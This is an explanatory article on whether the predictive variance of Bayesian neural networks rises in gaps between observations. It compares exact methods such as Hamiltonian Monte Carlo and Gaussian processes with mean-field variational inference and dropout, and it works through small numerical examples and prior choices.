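# In-between uncertainty in neural networks: whether predictive variance rises where there are no data, and how to test it

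## Predictive variance and what it means for it to rise between observations

A statistical model that attaches error bars to its predictions has in-between uncertainty when those error bars are wider in a gap between groups of observations than at the groups themselves. The topic comes from Bayesian machine learning, where researchers try to give neural networks usable measures of uncertainty. An ordinary neural network returns a single number for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Some kinds of work often require predictions inside gaps. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, mention data spread over space and time, and the search for good settings of a machine-learning system, where each trial takes a lot of computation and most of the range stays untried.

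The usual example is one-dimensional. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a sine wave and kept observations from only two separate intervals on the horizontal axis. They plotted a small network's average prediction with a band of two standard deviations on either side, then repeated the plot with the same data and kind of network, changing only the method that computes the band. With a slow, nearly exact method, the band is narrow at both clusters of observations and widens between them. With a fast and popular method, it stays about as narrow in the gap as at the data, even though the observations hardly constrain the curve there. The curve could rise, dip or run straight across the gap and still fit both clusters equally well.

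### From weights to a predictive distribution

Regression is the task of predicting a number y from an input x, given a dataset D of observed pairs. A neural network predicts y with a function f(x) whose shape depends on adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. The network in the picture, with one input and one hidden layer of 50 units, has 151 weights, counting the constant offsets. Ordinary training searches for a single good setting of θ.

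A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over settings instead. The modeller first chooses a prior p(θ), which fixes how plausible each setting is before any data come in; independent Gaussians are the common choice. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the observed outputs if θ were the true setting. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, the distribution over settings after the data:

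p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

Settings whose curves miss the observations end up with almost no probability. Settings whose curves pass close to the observations keep theirs, subject to the prior, whatever those curves do elsewhere. To predict at a new input, one averages over all settings in proportion to their posterior probability, and the result is the predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

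In practice, researchers approximate this integral for a neural network by drawing several parameter settings from the posterior (or an approximation to it), running the network with each, and measuring how much the predictions vary.

### Noise and ignorance

A future observation can differ from the average prediction for two reasons: the measurement is noisy, and the curve itself is uncertain. If the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere, the law of total variance separates them:

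Var(y | x, D) = σ² + Var[f(x) | D]

The noise variance σ² is the aleatoric part, which remains however many observations we collect. The variance of f(x) across the posterior is the epistemic part, which comes from limited data and shrinks when we add observations in the right place. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (Bramlage and Curio, 2025) uses the same sum but lets the noise variance change with x.

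Suppose the noise variance is σ² = 0.01, as in the picture, and five networks drawn from the posterior predict 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 at an input inside a cluster. The variance of their predictions is 0.0002, so the total variance is 0.0102, nearly all of it from noise. In the middle of the gap, the same networks predict −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The variance of their predictions is 0.18 and the total is 0.19, nearly all of it from disagreement between the networks. A batch of measurements in the gap would remove most of the 0.18 but none of the 0.01 that comes from noise.

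Constant noise adds the same variance everywhere, so it doesn't change whether the variance rises in a gap, but it can make a rise hard to see. With a noise variance of 0.01, if the epistemic variance grew tenfold in the gap, from 0.0002 to 0.002, the standard deviation of y would increase only from 0.101 to 0.110, and the two bands would look alike on a plot. Noise that varies with x is a bigger problem because a model can widen its error bars in a gap by predicting noisier measurements there. We therefore use "predictive variance" to mean the variance of f(x) alone unless we mention noise.

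The split between noise and epistemic variance depends mostly on the chosen class of models, as Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*. The roll of a die is noise to a model that ignores how the die left the hand, but a model that tracked every detail of the motion could predict it. They make an exception for quantum randomness, which no richer model removes. Epistemic variance is therefore always relative to a model, and so is any claim that it should rise between observations.

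### Getting at the posterior

The posterior of a neural network has no closed form, so researchers approximate it and check the approximations against a few reference methods.

Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. One picks a family of simple distributions q(θ) and searches it for the member closest to the posterior, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. That divergence involves the unknown posterior, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising a quantity that does not, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

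ELBO = Σₙ E_q[log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

The sum is large when networks drawn from q fit the observations, and the KL term penalizes q for moving away from the prior. The ELBO is called an evidence lower bound because it never exceeds log p(D), the logarithm of the evidence. The gap between the two is exactly the KL divergence between q and the posterior. The most common family for q gives every weight its own independent Gaussian. Using this family is called mean-field variational inference (MFVI), the fast method in the picture.

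Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior itself. It treats the network's weights as the position of a particle on a landscape that is lower where posterior probability is higher. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion for a number of small steps using the slope of the landscape, and then accepts or rejects the final position by a rule that corrects for simulation errors. Using the slope lets the particle travel far and still land somewhere probable. Neal (1995), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, applied the method to neural networks under its older name, hybrid Monte Carlo, and showed that it outperforms random-walk methods. Given enough time, the samples are exact, but HMC is slow because every small step needs a pass over the whole dataset. For their 50-unit network, Foong, Li and colleagues discarded the first 10,000 iterations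 and collected samples over the next 20,000.

A Gaussian process (GP) puts a distribution directly on functions rather than on weights. The function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with a mean and a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated before any data are seen. If the noise is also Gaussian, the predictive variance has an exact formula. GPs matter for neural networks because a Bayesian network with suitably scaled priors approaches a GP as its layers become infinitely wide. Foong, Burt and colleagues use this limiting GP alongside HMC as a reference for what exact inference would give.

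### The definition

Let p and q be two inputs at separate groups of observations, and let r be a point on the straight line between them, in a region without observations. A model shows in-between uncertainty at r if

Var[f(r) | D] > Var[f(p) | D] and Var[f(r) | D] > Var[f(q) | D].

The variance between the observations must exceed the larger of the two end values, so a variance that only climbs from a well-measured cluster towards a poorly measured one does not count. A rise of only one per cent would satisfy this inequality but is too small to be useful, so we also want a reference such as HMC for how large the rise should be.

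If a model's predictive variance is convex in x, the model has no in-between uncertainty anywhere, for any dataset. The graph of a convex function never rises above the line segment joining two of its points, so the variance between p and q cannot exceed the larger of its values at p and q.

Such models need not be defective. Take Bayesian linear regression, which fits a line f(x) = a + bx and treats a and b as uncertain. With ten observations at x = −1, ten at x = 1, noise variance 0.01 and a flat prior, exact inference gives

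Var[f(x) | D] = 0.0005 (1 + x²).

The variance is 0.0010 at each cluster and 0.0005 halfway between them. This fall is correct if the truth is a line, because the line's height at the midpoint is the average of its heights at the two clusters and so depends on all twenty observations. Foong, Burt and colleagues raise this case against their own argument, since it shows that a missing rise does not prove that inference is bad. A missing rise is evidence of bad inference only if the variance of the same model's exact posterior is shown to rise. For networks, they rely on HMC and the limiting GP to show this.

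### Properties that are easy to confuse with it

Error bars that widen beyond the outermost data are the property most likely to be confused with a rise in variance between clusters, but a model can have either without the other. In the linear model, the variance at x = 3 is 0.0050, five times its value at the clusters, yet it does not rise at all in the gap. In the slides for their workshop talk, Foong and colleagues describe MFVI on the sine data as uncertain outside the clusters but not between them. A GP with a periodic kernel can show the reverse. Suppose the clusters are again at −1 and 1, and the kernel repeats every 6 units. If correlations fade quickly enough within a period, the variance rises at 0. But the kernel makes x = 5 equivalent to x = −1, so the variance at x = 5, far beyond the data, drops back to its value at a cluster.

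*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) tests for a stronger property than either of these, "distance-aware variance", which grows with distance from the training data. A model with this property has wide error bars both outside the data and in the gaps, because the middle of a gap is farther from the nearest observation than its edges are.

Calibration, by contrast, concerns whether stated probabilities match long-run frequencies. A calibrated model's 95% intervals should contain about 95% of new observations. This coverage is averaged over all inputs, so it can hide failures in a gap between observations. For example, if 2% of test points lie in the gap and none of their intervals contain the observed value, overall coverage is still about 95% when 97% of the intervals elsewhere do.

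Prediction intervals can have the right coverage on average without widening between observations, as conformal prediction shows. In the simplest version, which Haußmann and colleagues describe, one trains a network on part of the data, computes its absolute errors on the rest, finds the size that about 95% of those errors stay below, and puts an interval of that half-width around every future prediction. This guarantees at least 95% coverage on average, with almost no assumptions about the model, as long as new points come from the same source as the old ones. The intervals have the same width in the gap as at the clusters. Conversely, dividing a good model's predictive variance by 100 at every input preserves the rise but can ruin the calibration.

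Haußmann and colleagues also trained neural network classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points, with a square removed from the middle of the data, and scored them on held-out points. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.032 for both HMC and a mean-field network, even though their maps of uncertainty differed. HMC separated the places where the classes overlap from the places where data were missing. The mean-field network was also uncertain inside the missing square, but that uncertainty showed up as aleatoric, as if the labels there were noisy. Its epistemic uncertainty rose only beyond the outer edges of the data, so someone using it to decide where to collect more data would not have sampled the square.

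Out-of-distribution detection is the task of flagging inputs unlike the training data. Researchers usually score it by whether these inputs tend to rank higher in uncertainty than familiar ones. Bramlage and Curio, who tested a depth-estimation network on mirrored images and on a different image collection, aim for relative epistemic scores, since multiplying every score by a thousand doesn't change the ranking. Whether success at this task implies that variance rises in gaps depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie. The linear model would correctly flag x = 3 but rank x = 0, in the middle of the gap, as the most familiar input of all. MFVI and Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty from repeated predictions with randomly chosen units switched off, can lack the rise even though, as Foong, Burt and colleagues note, both have done well at out-of-distribution detection.

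### Where the term comes from

The observation is much older than the term "in-between uncertainty". In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) derived error bars for network outputs by fitting a Gaussian over the weights around a trained network. According to Foong, Burt and colleagues, he noticed that the error bars widened away from the data only if the Gaussian had a full covariance, which describes how each weight varies with every other, but he did not explain why in detail.

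Foong, Li and colleagues named the property at a 2019 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. They were trying to explain why MFVI did poorly in tasks where a system must choose actions under uncertainty, even though it was among the best methods on the standard regression benchmarks, whose scores penalise overconfidence. Part of their explanation was that the benchmarks sampled test points uniformly from the whole dataset. The test points therefore fell in the same regions as the training points, so a method could score well even if its error bars were far too narrow in every gap.

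## What a Gaussian process and an exactly solved network predict in a gap

Exact inference is the standard for judging a missing rise, and for a Gaussian process with Gaussian noise it takes one line of algebra:

Var[f(x) | D] = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

The term k(x, x) is the prior variance, the model's uncertainty about the function's value at x before any observations. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that the observations remove. X is the list of observed inputs, so k(x, X) is a row of covariances between the function's value at x and its values at those inputs, and k(X, x) is the same row written as a column. The matrix K contains the covariances among the function's values at the observed inputs, and σ²I adds the noise variance along its diagonal. Inverting K + σ²I gives noisy observations less weight and prevents the formula from counting the same information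 twice when two observed inputs are close together.

The observed outputs do not appear in this formula, so with a fixed kernel they affect only the average prediction. Outputs that lie on a flat line and outputs that jump about give the same error bars if the inputs are the same.

Nor can extra data raise the variance. This is easiest to see by adding observations one at a time, the form that Oliveira, Wang and colleagues (2025) use in *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators*. Let V(x) be the current variance at x, and C(x, z) the current covariance between the function's values at x and z. After a new observation at z, the variance at x becomes

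V(x) − C(x, z)² / (V(z) + σ²)

The subtracted term is a square divided by a positive number, so it is never negative.

### The length scale sets the size of the rise

The running example of Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The prior variance is 1 everywhere, and the covariance between two function values depends only on the distance between their inputs. The length scale ℓ is roughly how far the input must move before the function can change much.

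With ℓ = 1, the variance at x = 0 is 1 before any data. A noise-free observation at −1 reduces it by 0.37. Another at 1 reduces it by only 0.28 more, because the two observations carry some of the same information, and leaves 0.35. Adding observations at −2 and 2 lowers the variance to 0.24, even though they are farther from 0, because two points on each side give a rough estimate of how steeply the function enters the gap. The variance in a gap therefore depends on more than the distance to the nearest observation.

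With only the observations at −1 and 1, the variance at 0 is 1 − 1/cosh(1/ℓ²). The table gives this variance for four length scales, first without noise and then with a noise variance of 0.01.

| Length scale ℓ | Variance at 0, no noise | Variance at −1 and 1, noise 0.01 | Variance at 0, noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.0099 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.0099 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.0098 | 0.036 |
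| 4 | 0.002 | 0.0096 | 0.0072 |

The data are the same in every row. At a length scale of 0.5, the two observations barely reduce the uncertainty in the middle of the gap, while at 2 they remove nearly all of it. The size of the rise therefore depends on how smooth the modeller assumes the function to be.

In the last row, the predictive variance does not rise in the gap when the observations are noisy. Functions with a length scale of 4 are close to straight over a gap of width 2, so the value in the middle is close to the average of the values at the two ends, and averaging two noisy measurements gives a better estimate than either alone. A squared-exponential kernel produces a rise only if the gap is wide enough relative to its length scale and the noise is small enough.

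In practice, people usually choose the length scale ℓ that maximizes the marginal likelihood, which measures how probable the observed outputs are. The outputs then affect the variance through ℓ. Suppose there are two noise-free observations and the candidate length scales are 0.5, 1 and 2. If both outputs equal 1, the most likely length scale is 2, which makes the outputs 1.8 times as probable as 0.5 does, and the variance in the middle of the gap is 0.03. If the outputs are 1 and −1, the most likely length scale is 0.5, which makes them 3.7 times as probable as 2 does, and the variance is 0.96. A new observation can therefore widen the error bars in a gap if it shows that the function is rougher than it had seemed.

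Two observations provide little evidence for choosing one length scale. If we instead give the three length scales equal prior probability and average over them, the variance at 0 in the case with two equal outputs is about 0.48, sixteen times the variance from the selected length scale alone. Most of the uncertainty in this gap is about how smooth the function is, and using a single fitted length scale leaves it out.

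### Exact inference without a rise

Bayesian linear regression, whose variance fell between the two clusters in the earlier example, is also a Gaussian process, with a kernel that allows only straight lines. Rasmussen and Williams write its predictive variance as xᵀA⁻¹x, where A⁻¹ is the posterior covariance of the coefficients and x includes a constant entry for the intercept. A covariance matrix cannot give a negative variance in any direction, so this expression is a convex quadratic in x for any data set. The variance therefore cannot be higher inside a gap than at both of its edges, and better inference would not change that.

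Changing the model can change whether the variance rises in a gap. Suppose f(x) = a + bx, with independent standard Gaussian priors on a and b, and we observe the function without noise at −1 and 1. The two points determine the line, so the variance is zero everywhere. Now suppose we add a term cx², with the same independent prior on c. Because x² equals 1 at both observations, the data determine b and the sum a + c, but not a and c separately. The variance becomes ½(1 − x²)², which is zero at the observations and 0.5 halfway between them. Both calculations are exact. The variance rises only in the second model because only that model contains different functions that agree at −1 and 1 but disagree at 0.

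### What an infinitely wide network predicts

To find out what kind of prior a neural network has, take one with a single input and a single hidden layer of H units:

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ h(wⱼx + cⱼ)

Here h is the activation function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All the parameters have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero, and each output weight vⱼ has variance σ_w²/H. The sum then has H independent, identically distributed terms with mean zero, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian as H grows. The same holds jointly for the function's values at any finite set of inputs, so the limit is a Gaussian process. Its kernel is the bias variance σ_b² plus σ_w² times the average of h(wx + c) h(wx′ + c) over the priors of w and c.

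In the 1990s, Neal proved the result for networks with one hidden layer. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee et al., 2017) extended it to deep networks by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews et al., 2018) let all the layers grow together, at specified rates, and then used sampling to compare finite Bayesian networks with their infinite-width limits.

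Dividing the weight variance by the layer width is essential. Foong, Burt and colleagues point out that a network with four hidden layers of 50 units and the common standard Gaussian prior on every weight has a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin, far too large for data scaled to vary by about 1. The prior variances must also be finite. Infinite-variance priors lead to a different, heavy-tailed kind of process, according to Fortuin's survey *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021).

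For the ReLU, the average in the kernel has a closed form, which Cho and Saul published in 2009. Each layer's kernel follows from the kernel k of the layer before it:

k_next(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(k(x, x) k(x′, x′)) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

The angle θ is the one whose cosine is the correlation between x and x′ under k. With one input, one hidden layer and both variances set to 1, the formula simplifies to

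k(x, x′) = 1 + (1/2π) [|x − x′| + (π − θ)(1 + xx′)]

where θ is the angle between the vectors (1, x) and (1, x′). We can put this kernel straight into the variance formula. For observations at −1 and 1 with noise variance 0.01, the variance is 0.0099 at the observations and 0.086 at 0, so this infinitely wide network has a clear rise.

Moving both observations three units to the right, to 2 and 4, would change nothing under a squared-exponential kernel, because the distances are the same. Under the ReLU kernel, the variance is now about 0.010 at each observation and 0.006 at the midpoint. It falls between the observations, where before the move it rose, although the inference is exact in both cases.

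This happens because of where the hidden units bend. A ReLU unit is flat on one side of the point x = −c/w and sloped on the other, so the network's function consists of straight pieces and can bend only at those points. With standard Gaussian priors on w and c, half of the bends fall between −1 and 1, and only about 7% between 2 and 4. Typical functions from the prior are therefore nearly straight over the shifted gap, where the network behaves much like linear regression. Modellers usually centre their inputs before training, which puts a gap in the middle of the data near zero, where bends are common, but helps less with a gap off to one side.

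The limit matters for finite networks because it applies to the posterior as well as the prior. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) credits Hron and colleagues with showing that a network's exact posterior converges to that of the matching Gaussian process as its width grows. The limiting GP's predictions have no sampling error, so they can be used to check HMC. On a dataset with two clusters, Foong, Burt and colleagues found the two almost indistinguishable for a network of only 50 hidden units.

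The Gaussian process (GP) is a reference for the variance, not a replacement for the network. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) notes that infinitely wide networks predict less well in practice than finite ones. A GP's prediction at any input is also a single Gaussian, while a finite network's need not be. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) solved a finite case exactly by restricting the inner weights to a discrete set of values. Each setting of those weights leaves a linear regression on the final layer, so the prediction is a weighted mixture of Gaussians. In some cases the mixture has several separate peaks. Two sharp peaks can have the same variance as one broad one, and the difference may matter to someone who has to act on a prediction in a gap.

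### Whether the variance ought to rise

The claim that a good network should be less certain in a gap usually comes as an intuition. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. The prior gives real weight to functions that agree at both groups of observations and differ in the gap, by more than the noise leaves open at the observations themselves.
2. Exact inference keeps all of these functions, each in proportion to its prior weight and its fit to the data.
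3. The prior is a fair statement of what the modeller believes about the function.
4. A good approximation preserves the features of the exact posterior that matter for the task, and in some tasks the variance inside gaps is one of them.

If the prior contains such functions, Bayes' rule implies that the exact variance rises. If the prior is also fair, the rise is correct, and few people would dispute that an approximation that loses it has lost something the user needed. The points open to dispute are whether the prior contains such functions and whether it is fair.

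Introductions to the subject tend to leave out the prior, the assumption about which functions are possible. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) says that epistemic uncertainty should be low, probably zero, inside the training set and high outside it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) argues that a model should have more epistemic uncertainty on a new domain because its training data included none of that domain. Neither conclusion follows without a prior.

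Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) challenged this step in a workshop paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* In their thought experiment, a model allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Data from one small region are enough to show that g is the true one. The model then has no uncertainty anywhere, even far from the data, although its inference is flawless.

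A network is much more flexible than a choice between two functions, so we need to look at how its prior behaves in practice. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021), D'Angelo and Henning start with a case where the variance behaves as desired. The GP variance formula is the prior variance minus a weighted sum of the kernel values k(x, xᵢ), one for each observation. With a squared-exponential kernel, the prior variance is constant and the sum resembles a kernel density estimate, a standard estimate of how densely data lie around a point, made by placing a small bump on each observation and adding the bumps. The variance is then roughly a constant minus the density of the data, so it is high wherever data are scarce, including in gaps.

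This analogy fails for the ReLU kernel in two ways. The kernel's prior variance grows with distance from the origin, and D'Angelo and Henning could not interpret its covariances as a measure of distance between inputs. They found that, for points drawn from two Gaussians, the variance followed the shape of the data much less closely under the ReLU kernel than under the squared-exponential kernel. Finite networks sampled with HMC gave similar results to their infinite counterparts, so the infinite-width limit does not cause the mismatch. When they replaced the ReLU with a cosine activation, whose kernel is close to the squared exponential, the variance followed the data again. They also compared two versions of a network that differed only in the scale of the prior on the weights. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data was vastly different.

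For images, they used an infinitely wide ReLU network to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per task. They then took pictures of clothing from a different dataset and compared the one with the lowest uncertainty to the held-out test digit with the highest. The clothing picture had much lower uncertainty, which shows that the network can be less uncertain about an unfamiliar kind of image than about a digit, but not how often this happens.

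They also point out that a rise in variance can be a sign of a worse model. They fitted periodic data with a squared-exponential kernel and with a periodic kernel. The squared-exponential kernel gave high variance away from the observations, while the periodic kernel did not, because it could extend the pattern indefinitely. The periodic kernel made the data nearly 60 times as probable, and its average error on held-out points was about half as large, 0.014 against 0.029. If a function is known to repeat, and other cycles cover the part of the pattern that falls in the gap, predictions there should be confident, and requiring the variance to rise would mean discarding correct information about the function.

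I think this settles part of the dispute. Exact Bayesian inference does not by itself imply that variance rises where data are missing, and the shifted observations at 2 and 4 show that it does not rise for one common architecture. But the objection is to the very broad claim that a network's uncertainty can pick out any unfamiliar input. The four premises concern only a function that the modeller believes could vary inside a particular gap. For such a function, narrow error bars in the gap are a mistake, whether or not the network's uncertainty can pick out pictures of clothing.

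Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels applies, not whether the input belongs with the training data. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane shares the features that separate the two. They add that as familiar data accumulate, epistemic uncertainty shrinks on unfamiliar inputs too. This is a good reason not to use epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. In regression across a gap, though, the question is about the function's value, which the posterior does describe.

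Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained networks on 370 noisy points from a wavy one-dimensional function and tested them beyond both ends of the data rather than in a gap. A ReLU network with 200 hidden units, sampled with HMC, showed none of the expected increase in uncertainty, and wider networks were so overconfident that their intervals almost never contained the true curve. They warn that their sampler may have explored the posterior poorly, and the trend with width supports this. As a network widens, its exact posterior should approach that of the limiting GP, so the growing overconfidence suggests a problem with the sampler more than with the model.

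### Choosing a prior that deserves the rise

If the prior determines the predictive variance in a gap, the obvious remedy is to choose a better prior. Priors are usually chosen for convenience. In the benchmark that accompanies the software library *probly* (2026), for example, the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.5 for one image dataset and 0.05 for another, where the prior is centred on the weights of an already trained network. It would be hard to say what either number implies about the function between two groups of observations.

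One remedy is to specify the prior over functions directly. *laplax* (2025), another software library, offers a method that places a GP prior on the network's outputs instead of the standard Gaussian prior on its weights, which the documentation describes as problematic. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* does something similar by learning the activation functions too, so that a shallow, wide network reproduces a chosen prior over functions. D'Angelo and Henning were wary of such methods because the modeller has to specify the region of inputs where the prior should hold, and nobody can list in advance all the places where strange inputs might appear. This is a serious problem for detecting strange inputs but a much smaller one for gaps, because a gap has observations on both sides. With a few input dimensions, any region that covers the data can easily cover the gap as well.

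The other remedy is to learn the prior from a collection of related datasets, as Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) do in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*. Small auxiliary networks turn each observation into one pseudo-observation per layer, each with its own noise level. Given these pseudo-observations and the weights sampled for the earlier layers, each layer is a Bayesian linear regression with an exact solution. Training adjusts both the auxiliary networks and the prior over the weights. The training objective is the ELBO on part of each dataset plus a score for predicting the rest.

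After the model was trained on many random sawtooth functions, step functions or synthetic heart traces, functions drawn from its learned prior were almost indistinguishable from the real ones. The posterior was more uncertain away from the observations, but its samples kept the right shape. Between two observed points, a sampled step function still looked like a step function, and the samples differed in where the jump occurred. This is what the third premise requires, because the model's predictions are uncertain about features that vary between datasets and confident about features the datasets share.

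Rochussen and Fortuin then tested a gap in real data. They predicted rainfall over a part of Europe centred on Switzerland from longitude, latitude and temperature, after removing every observation inside Switzerland. Predictive uncertainty was higher there. This result comes from a single test task, and mountains may make rainfall harder to predict even where there are observations, so I'd treat it as an illustration more than a measurement. The method also needs many related datasets. They say that finding a good prior remains an unsolved problem for someone with only one dataset.

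The prior still affects uncertainty when it is placed on something other than the weights. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) places it on the unknown distribution of the data instead. Uncertainty then remains where there are no observations, but its size depends on the base measure, the modeller's initial guess at that distribution.

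The quality of the inference still matters with a better prior. Rochussen and Fortuin ran several inference methods under a standard prior and a learned one, using 16 test datasets for each kind of problem. The learned prior almost always improved the predictions, but large differences between the methods remained. In a separate test, they drew the data from the network's own prior, so that the prior was correct, and measured how far each approximation was from the true posterior. Mean-field inference was farther off when the noise was small, which is also when observations constrain the function most tightly and a rise in variance between them should be easiest to see.

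## Why independent weights and dropout lose the rise

In the sine-wave experiment, Foong, Li and colleagues fitted a network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units in four ways. The error bars widened in the gap in the data with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and linearised Laplace, but not with mean-field variational inference (MFVI). Linearised Laplace is a decades-old technique that fits a correlated Gaussian over the weights, centred on their trained values, and predicts with a linear approximation of the network.

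The fourth method was variational inference with a Gaussian that lets any pair of weights be correlated. Its error bars also widened in the gap, though they were slightly too wide at the data. This method maximises the same objective as MFVI and differs only in allowing correlations, which suggests that MFVI's variance fails to rise in the gap because it treats the weights as independent.

In a further test, Foong, Li and colleagues fitted three ReLU networks to narrow down the cause. In the first, they applied MFVI to every weight. In the second, they trained the input weights to fixed values and applied MFVI only to the output weights. In the third, they again fixed the input weights but inferred the output weights exactly by Bayesian linear regression, which keeps their correlations. The variance rose in the gap only in the third network. Because the second and third networks both had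 fixed input weights, the difference comes from correlations among the output weights.

### Three weights that have to move together

A network with three weights is small enough to solve by hand:

f(x) = w₁ relu(x) + w₂ relu(−x) + b

Its graph is two straight lines that meet at x = 0. The height there is b, and w₁ and w₂ set how steeply the function climbs to the right and to the left. Suppose each weight has an independent standard Gaussian prior, the noise variance is 0.01, and we have one observation at −1 and one at 1. At the three inputs of interest,

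f(−1) = w₂ + b,  f(0) = b,  f(1) = w₁ + b.

The observations fix only two sums of the three unknowns b, w₁ and w₂. If we raise b by 0.5 and lower both slopes by 0.5, the function keeps its values at −1 and 1 but is 0.5 higher at 0. Only the prior limits the size of such a change. The curve can move in the gap without moving at the data only if w₁ and w₂ offset every change in b.

The function is linear in its weights, so the exact posterior is Gaussian. Its precision matrix, which is the inverse of its covariance matrix, is the prior's contribution plus 100 times that of each observation. In the order w₁, w₂, b, it is

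| | w₁ | w₂ | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 101 | 0 | 100 |
| w₂ | 0 | 101 | 100 |
| b | 100 | 100 | 201 |

Inverting this matrix gives b a variance of 0.336 and a correlation of −0.985 with each slope. At x = 1, the negative correlation between w₁ and b cancels most of their combined variance, leaving 0.0099.

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) restates a known result for the best independent Gaussian in linear regression. MFVI finds the correct mean and gives each weight a variance of one divided by the matching diagonal entry of the precision matrix. Each slope therefore gets 1/101 = 0.0099 and b gets 1/201 = 0.0050. The value for b is the variance it would have if we already knew both slopes, since each observation would then measure b directly. The variances of independent weights add, so the variance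 at x = 1 is 0.0149.

| Input | Exact variance | Best independent Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0149 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.088 | 0.0075 |
| 0 | 0.336 | 0.0050 |

The exact variance is 34 times larger in the middle of the gap than at the data, but with independent weights it is three times smaller there. No other independent distribution, Gaussian or not, would fix this, because independence makes the variance at 1 equal to the variance of w₁ plus the variance of b, which can never be less than the variance of b.

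An independent Gaussian could give b its correct variance of 0.336, but this would lower the ELBO, the objective that MFVI maximises. The wider distribution for b is closer to the prior, which improves the ELBO by about 1.9. But b also affects the predictions at −1 and 1, and without compensation from the slopes, the expected fit to the two observations worsens by about 33.

More precise data widen the discrepancy. If the noise variance falls to 0.0001, the exact variance at 0 barely changes, because the observations still contain no information about how each sum is divided between its two weights. The independent Gaussian's variance there falls to 0.00005, which is over 6,000 times smaller than the exact variance.

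In a real network, the bends can also move. Foong, Li and colleagues analysed a network with two ReLU units and many observations at each of two inputs. The bends could lie almost anywhere between the two inputs without changing the fit, and their positions did vary among functions sampled with HMC. But shifting a bend by changing one bias also changes the height of the curve at the right-hand observations, unless the other weights compensate. MFVI can't represent this compensation. Foong, Li and colleagues say that in practice MFVI switches off unneeded hidden units, so that few weights have to be precise.

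The argument depends on each unit affecting the function over a long range. Foong, Li and colleagues attribute the rise in an earlier mean-field network to its radial basis units, which respond only to inputs near a centre. The weight on a unit centred in the gap can be very uncertain without affecting the fit to the data.

### What one hidden layer rules out

Foong, Burt and colleagues proved that the problem affects every network with one hidden ReLU layer, whatever its width. Their result for Monte Carlo dropout has the shorter proof. To make a prediction, dropout switches each hidden unit off with a fixed probability ρ and leaves the trained weights alone. If aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i, which is a linear function of x plus a constant, the prediction is

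f(x) = b + Σᵢ εᵢ wᵢ relu(aᵢ(x))

where εᵢ is 0 with probability ρ and 1 otherwise. The units switch off independently, so their variances add:

Var[f(x)] = ρ(1 − ρ) Σᵢ wᵢ² relu(aᵢ(x))²

The square of a ReLU is zero up to some point and then curves upwards, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions with positive coefficients is also convex. The predictive variance of such a dropout network is therefore convex in x (their Theorem 2), so it cannot rise in a gap.

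The formula also shows that the spread depends little on the amount of data. The data affect it only through the trained weights, and the user chooses ρ. Foong, Burt and colleagues cite earlier work showing that duplicating every observation leaves dropout's predictive distribution unchanged, whereas an exact posterior would narrow. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues fitted a model with ten adjustable weights to noisy data from a known function. Switching the weights on or off in every combination gives 1,024 functions, and the true function was not among them. That alone need not make the error bars bad, because any finite set of functions will almost surely miss the true one. Their stronger objection is that the trained weights determine all 1,024 functions at once, so dropout cannot separately adjust the functions' spread to match the uncertainty that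 remains after seeing the data.

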